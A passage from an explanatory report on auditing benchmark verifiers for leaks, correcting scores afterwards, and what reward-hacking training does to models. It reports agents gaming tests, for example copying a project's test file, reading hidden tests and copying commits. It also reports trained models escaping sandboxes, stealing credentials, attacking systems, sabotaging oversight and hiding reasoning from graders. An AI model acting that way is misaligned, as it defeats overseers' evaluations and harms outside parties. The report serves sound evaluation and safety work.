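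In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from three colleagues, but the verifier passed a run that sent one of the requests twice. Abrich confirmed six such errors across 48 tasks, from two task templates. WorkArena's verifier, when called once after the agent submitted a form, passed all 36 valid runs that filled in an unrequested field. Neither verifier passed any run in which Abrich confirmed that requested work was missing or wrong.

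The extra payment request is a case of weak scoring, not an access leak, so a privilege audit would have found nothing wrong. Abrich's conditions for a meaningful test apply to privilege audits all the same:

| Precondition | In Abrich's audit | For the ABS judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each run starts from the same state | A fresh serial number in every run spoiled 27 of 84 planned pairs | A new container and a new conversation for each run |
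| A reference solution that the verifier accepts | The benchmark's own solution | A patch known to be correct |
| Control over actions by program | Edited and replayed runs | Changing one stored item and leaving the rest alone |
| A deterministic verifier that the auditor can call unmodified | Both benchmarks' verifiers | Not met, so the audit needs identical reruns |
| Evidence independent of the verifier | A separate look at the stored data | A copy of the judge's input, saved by another program |
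| A fixed verifier | Hashes of the software | Hashes of the prompt and container, and a fixed model version |

Abrich says that any part of a verifier that uses a language-model judge needs separate treatment. The comparison with identical reruns is one way to do this, but it gives an estimate over hundreds of pairs instead of a definite answer about each one.

### Finding a leak and ruling one out

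Once an auditor finds a leak, anyone with access to the system can confirm it by repeating the test. Showing that no leak exists is much harder, because the claim covers every possible input.

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) studied a related problem, whether any prompt within a length limit can make a model reveal a secret. They proved that, for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed prompt, but finding one may take an impractical amount of time. Unless the classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most theorists doubt, no general method can give every safe model a short proof of safety that a computer can check quickly.

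Noninterference has the same structure. Two forbidden inputs that lead to different verdicts disprove it, but proving it requires a statement about all inputs. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Feng and Stiller also describe restricted types of model that a computer can certify efficiently.

Their experiments show how much a limited search can miss. They trained two models to hold invented 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them, then tried all 4,096 prompts from a fixed set on each of 48 combinations of secret and trained model. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt revealed the secret. An auditor who tried only 256 random prompts would be expected to miss the leak in 41% of those 30. Most of these expected misses come from 13 combinations in which seven or fewer prompts worked. If only one prompt works, the auditor has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding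 it.

A search method that favoured prompts similar to those that had already worked found about 28% of the successful prompts in 256 tries, compared with 6% for random choice. But it still missed every leak in about 43% of the leaking cases, no better than random choice, because it had no successful prompts to guide it until it found its first leak.

Even if a sample of 256 contained no successful prompts, there could still be up to 46 among the 4,096, at 95% confidence. That is about 1%, close to what the 3/n rule gives.

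If the program that builds the judge's prompt has no permission to read the agent's name, and the name can't reach the judge by any other route, the auditor can check a short program and its permissions instead of testing how the judge reacts to thousands of names. The audit therefore starts with effective access. Paired tests are still useful for finding routes that the list left out.

### Who should audit

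The team that built the check should run most of these steps itself, because it can do so often and with little effort. But it will tend to look where it already expects problems. Abrich wrote all his test cases after reading the verifiers' code, and he acknowledges that the pattern of errors he found partly reflects where he looked. A colleague from another team is likely to try different things, and an automated audit such as BenchJack can search the code for known flaws.

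A published score calls for more independence. Schröder keeps the exam in a separate program, which returns only totals and signs them with a secret key, so the system being trained can't alter its results. He acknowledges two limits. First, the same people operate both programs, so the examiner is independent of the trained model but not of the authors. Second, outsiders can't check the signatures, because checking them requires the same secret key that creates them. A public-key signature would solve the second problem, but only an outside auditor with a frozen copy of the system could do much about the first.

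#### The auditor's own access

The access matrix lets the auditor read almost everything, so the audit itself can leak privileged material. Copies of the hidden tests in an audit folder are as useful to an agent as the originals. The audit's records therefore need at least as much protection as the privileged material, and the marked strings and planted leaks should be used only in a copy of the system that never produces real verdicts.

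Write access is more dangerous. In an early version of Abrich's audit, the program that filled in WorkArena's forms shared a settings object with the verifier. In nine runs, it replaced the serial number the verifier expected with its own. The verifier passed all nine, and Abrich counted them as confirmed verifier errors. None of the automatic steps flagged the mistake. He found it later by reading the code and withdrew the results.

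The corrected program works on its own copy of the settings and checks four times during each run that the verifier's expectations haven't changed. But Abrich can't say whether this check would have caught the original mistake, because WorkArena itself changes the serial numbers, so the check would have rejected the affected type of run even without the mistake. He could find out by reintroducing the mistake.

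#### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to the system as it was configured that day, including settings that seem unimportant. Results can change even when the model's weights and the prompts stay the same. When Feng and Stiller ran prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 combinations changed from safe to leaking. In Schröder's exam, an untrained model answered 12 questions under one memory setting and none under another.

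Repeating everything after each small update would be expensive, but the cheaper steps can run automatically. A reasonable schedule for ABS would be:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Container, permissions, tools or network | Access list and marked strings |
| The program that builds the judge's prompt | Access list, marked strings and paired tests |
| The judge's model, its settings or the software that runs it | Identical reruns, paired tests and guesses |
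| The format or location of the logs | Log search, with a planted leak |
| The generator's model or tools | Access list for the generator, marked strings and log search |
| The access rule | The whole audit |

Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge, especially when another company hosts the judge. Running the judge every week on the same small set of patches, with identical inputs, can give early warning. If its verdicts start to differ from earlier ones more often, something has probably changed, and the old audit may no longer apply.

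## Correcting results after a leak

By the time an audit finds a leak, the developer usually has verdicts from while it was open. Whether those verdicts are still usable depends on whether the verifier or the agents received the leaked information. If the ABS judge could see the agents' names, the leak did not affect the patches, and the judge can grade the stored copies again without the names. If the agents could read the hidden tests, the patches may contain what the agents read. New tests would catch a patch that handles only the old inputs, but not one copied from a correct solution. The developer then needs new attempts, or at least an estimate based on the old ones.

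To estimate the corrected result, the developer searches the logs of the old attempts and sorts them. An attempt is exposed if its log shows that the agent reached the closed material, and clean if a complete log shows that it didn't. Sometimes very few attempts are affected. NIST, the US standards institute, searched the records of ten or more models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and found four cases in which a model had used a solution from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

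### Three pass rates from the same attempts

Suppose an agent makes 500 attempts at tasks like the ABS one and passes 350. The log search finds 60 exposed attempts, of which 55 passed.

| Treatment of the 60 exposed attempts | Pass rate | Assumption about what would have happened without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their verdicts | 350/500 = 70% | The agent would still have passed 55 of the 60 |
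| Drop them | 295/440 = 67% | It would have passed them as often as the clean ones |
| Count them all as failures | 295/500 = 59% | It would have failed all 60 |

If the log search missed nothing, the pass rate without the leak would be between 59% and 71%. The upper limit is slightly above the reported rate because, without the leak, the agent might also have passed the five exposed attempts it failed.

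The 67% is right only if exposure was unrelated to difficulty. Gui found that models tended to look for answers when they got stuck. Suppose half of the 500 attempts are at easy tasks and half at hard ones, and all 60 exposed attempts are at hard tasks. The agent passes 225 of the 250 easy attempts (90%) and 70 of the 190 clean hard ones (37%). Dropping the exposed attempts cuts the hard tasks' share of the total from 50% to 43%, which raises the score. Weighting the two halves equally again lowers it to about 63%. Even that is probably too high, since the agent may have looked at the tests on the hardest of the hard tasks.

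When METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, dropping the attempts in which the model cheated left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The result was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider this estimate, or the ones that count cheating as failure or as success, to be robust measurements.

Rerunning the tasks with the leak closed avoids these assumptions, and the result can be far from the cautious estimate. In Jain's rerun of SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73%, compared with a cautious estimate of about 32%.

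A re-run can also change the ranking. Jain compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor's Composer 2.5 originally came ninth with 79.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort came fifteenth with 76.3%. With the leaks closed, Composer came last with 71.6% and Opus rose to eighth with 76.1%. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the leaks, because the stricter setup also stopped agents from reading ordinary documentation online.

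### Which passes were unearned

A list of attempts in which the agent saw forbidden material isn't enough to decide which passes it earned. An agent can open a hidden file without using it, and it can pass without doing the task even if it saw nothing forbidden. Luo and colleagues, who described the agent that fitted a hash to a six-character clue, examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks.

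A program first flags suspicious events in a run, such as a search of the commit history, and checks whether text from that history appears in the submission. An LLM judge then reads the whole run, including the flags and the verifier's output, and labels the pass as legitimate or unearned. A second judge then tries to overturn that label. If the two disagree, a different model decides, which changed 7.9% of cases. A pass counts as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it.

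An unearned pass counts as a violation, meaning deliberate exploitation, only if the record shows how the agent got round the task, that it knowingly chose to do so, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. In one violation, Claude Fable 5 was supposed to write tests for a web project but instead downloaded the project's own version of the test file and copied it.

In another task, the same model wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. The verifier passed the work anyway. Luo and colleagues class this pass as unearned but not as a violation, because the model did the work openly and the verifier was too weak to enforce the file requirement.

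The distinction affects both the repair and what a developer can fairly say about the model. Copying requires closing the route to the copied material, while misplaced tests require a better check. But a developer who counts only violations may badly understate how inflated a score is. Of GPT-5.1 Codex's 104 passes on SWE-bench Pro, 2 were violations and another 29 were unearned for other reasons.

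It is hard to judge whether a pass was legitimate when an agent doesn't write down its intentions. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs independently and agreed on 34 when deciding only whether the pass was legitimate. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed on about 32 by chance alone. The judges matched the researchers on all 31 runs on which the two fully agreed, but those are presumably the easier ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) similarly found that, on programming tasks, an LLM judge was very good at recognising unambiguous cheating and extra hidden tests added little.

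#### How far the scores moved

Counting each task once per model, Luo and colleagues found violations in 196 of 3,391 passed tasks and other unearned passes in 117 more, about 9% in total. SWE-bench Pro accounted for 138 of the 196 violations. The paper doesn't give corrected scores, but its counts are enough to calculate them for the five models that made one attempt per task on that benchmark:

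| Model | Tasks | Passed | Unearned | Passed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 (74%) | 39 | 13 (19%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 4 | 32 (46%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 (100%) | 31 | 73 (70%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 (100%) | 73 | 31 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 (92%) | 4 | 92 (88%) |

These are samples of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The two perfect scores suggest that the sample of 104 was unusually favourable to those models.

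The correction turns Fable 5's lead of 16 tasks over Fable 5.1 into a deficit of 19, but this doesn't show which model is better at the tasks, because the correction counts every unearned pass as a failure. Fable 5 would draw level if it could honestly solve 19 of the 39 tasks where its pass was unearned. That is quite possible, since Fable 5.1 legitimately passed at least 20 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated.

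These results also don't show that the newest models are better behaved. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the network and the commit history, so some may have had fewer chances to cheat.

### Repairing the task before the re-run

A re-run is useful only if the repair has closed the leak. The attacker-and-fixer loop described earlier searches for new exploits, whereas Luo and colleagues started from exploits that agents had already used. For each of three tasks, they repaired the task, repeated the recorded exploit, and ran new attempts.

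In one task, an agent copied a fix from the commit history. Fixing the leak required removing that commit from the container the agent uses. The commit was also named in the task's settings, but deleting it there would have had no effect because the software that runs the benchmark ignores that field.

In another task, models had to produce a digital description of an industrial robot arm. Three models had downloaded a published description from three different places, so the researchers blocked network access instead of individual addresses. In nine new attempts, no model reached the description, and Fable 5 passed once by working out the geometry itself.

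The remaining task shows why repeating the old exploit isn't enough to test a repair. The first repair blocked the route through the commit history, so the recorded exploit failed. But a copy of the hidden test was still readable elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers deleted the copy, none of the later attempts reached the test, and one passed legitimately.

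Such small trials give only a rough estimate of how often agents can get access. If all nine attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

### When the verdicts have trained a model

A developer can recalculate a score after a leak, but can't simply remove a false positive's effect on a model's weights. Each rewarded shortcut made similar outputs more likely, and all later training started from the changed model.

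Very few false positives in the training data may be enough to teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and an editable file that tests the answer. They first collected 15,599 solutions by o4-mini that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were cheats, such as rewriting the test so that it always passes. They then fine-tuned smaller models on all of these solutions and trained them further by reinforcement learning with the same editable test.

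Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat only with the fine-tuning, and ended up cheating in 96% of attempts. On HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, the share of its passing solutions that involved cheating also rose, from 3% to 38%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, hardly cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

Removing the cheats before fine-tuning kept Qwen's cheating near zero and produced the most correct answers of any remedy tested. Penalising cheating during the later training also worked on the puzzle, but even the largest penalty left the cheating rate on HumanEval at 15%. For a developer who finds a leak late, these results favour going back to a copy of the model saved before the leak over trying to train the cheating out, but they come from small models and crude cheating.

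#### What such models go on to do

Larger models can learn worse behavior than cheating on tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a version of o3-mini that learned to hack unit tests. As training went on, it became more deceptive about its tool use and more inclined to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less so.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The same model before this training never made an unauthorised attack. That comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of the leaks from that of so much extra training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has a better control,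 a model trained in a patched version of the same environment. In that paper's experiments, teaching a model beforehand that hacking is acceptable did not stop wider misbehaviour once the model learned to hack.

Teaching a model good conduct first doesn't reliably stop it from learning to hack either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on rules that included never gaming an evaluation. It still learned to hack in leaky coding environments, even when the researchers kept rewarding it for following the rules. Some of the earlier training survived, since the model hacked less than the original model on simple text tasks unlike the ones it had trained on.

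The damage can be hard to see. Qi and colleagues' model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model favours the grader by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and the user or developer prefers another. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy writes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preference first. The difference between the copies rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b after training that taught it to hack, but changed far less for Kimi K2.5.

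Højmark and colleagues warn that more training may not fix this. A model that aims for approval and one that aims to do the task can behave identically while a grader is watching, so punishing bad behaviour may only teach the approval-seeking model what the grader currently penalizes.

Retraining on a repaired verifier needs monitoring too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired reward functions to train new agents, which had never seen the faulty reward, in simulated control problems. In a glucose-monitoring task, the repair worked at first, but performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

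### What a correction should state

A public correction should state who had access to what, since when, and which results the developer is withdrawing. Two AI companies have had to explain leaks during training that gave their verifiers reasoning traces they were not supposed to receive. Such leaks are a concern because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to omit incriminating thoughts from it.

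The starting date of a leak determines which results and models are affected. It should be the date the route opened, since the first known use may have come much later. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8% of reasoning traces reached Anthropic's reward function, and the error went unnoticed long enough to affect Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Version numbers also matter because people may still be using copies made before a fix. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed later commits from their containers, but Jain's team was using older ones.

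OpenAI asked Redwood Research to comment on a draft of its correction, which covered several models. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees that the leak probably did little harm. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the leak and found no difference in how well its reasoning revealed misbehaviour, but it had not retrained GPT-5.4 Thinking. The draft lacked facts that the reviewer needed, and OpenAI added the most important ones. It still withheld the total amount of training, which is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't rule out a small but important effect. The review adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on a fault. A correction should therefore name any later models trained on the affected model's outputs.

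For the 500 attempts above, a correction might read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| What was reachable | A folder with the hidden test inputs and stored values |
| By whom | The coding agent, in all 500 attempts; the logs show that it opened the folder in 60 |
| Since when | Container version 12, released on 3 March; earlier versions did not contain the folder |
| Results withdrawn | The pass rate of 70%; until a re-run, the developer can say only that it lies between 59% and 71% |
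| How the developer knows | A search of complete logs for all 500 attempts, tested with a planted leak |
| Repair | Folder removed; the old exploit fails, and 40 new attempts did not reach the tests |
| Training | No model was trained on these verdicts or on the agent's patches |
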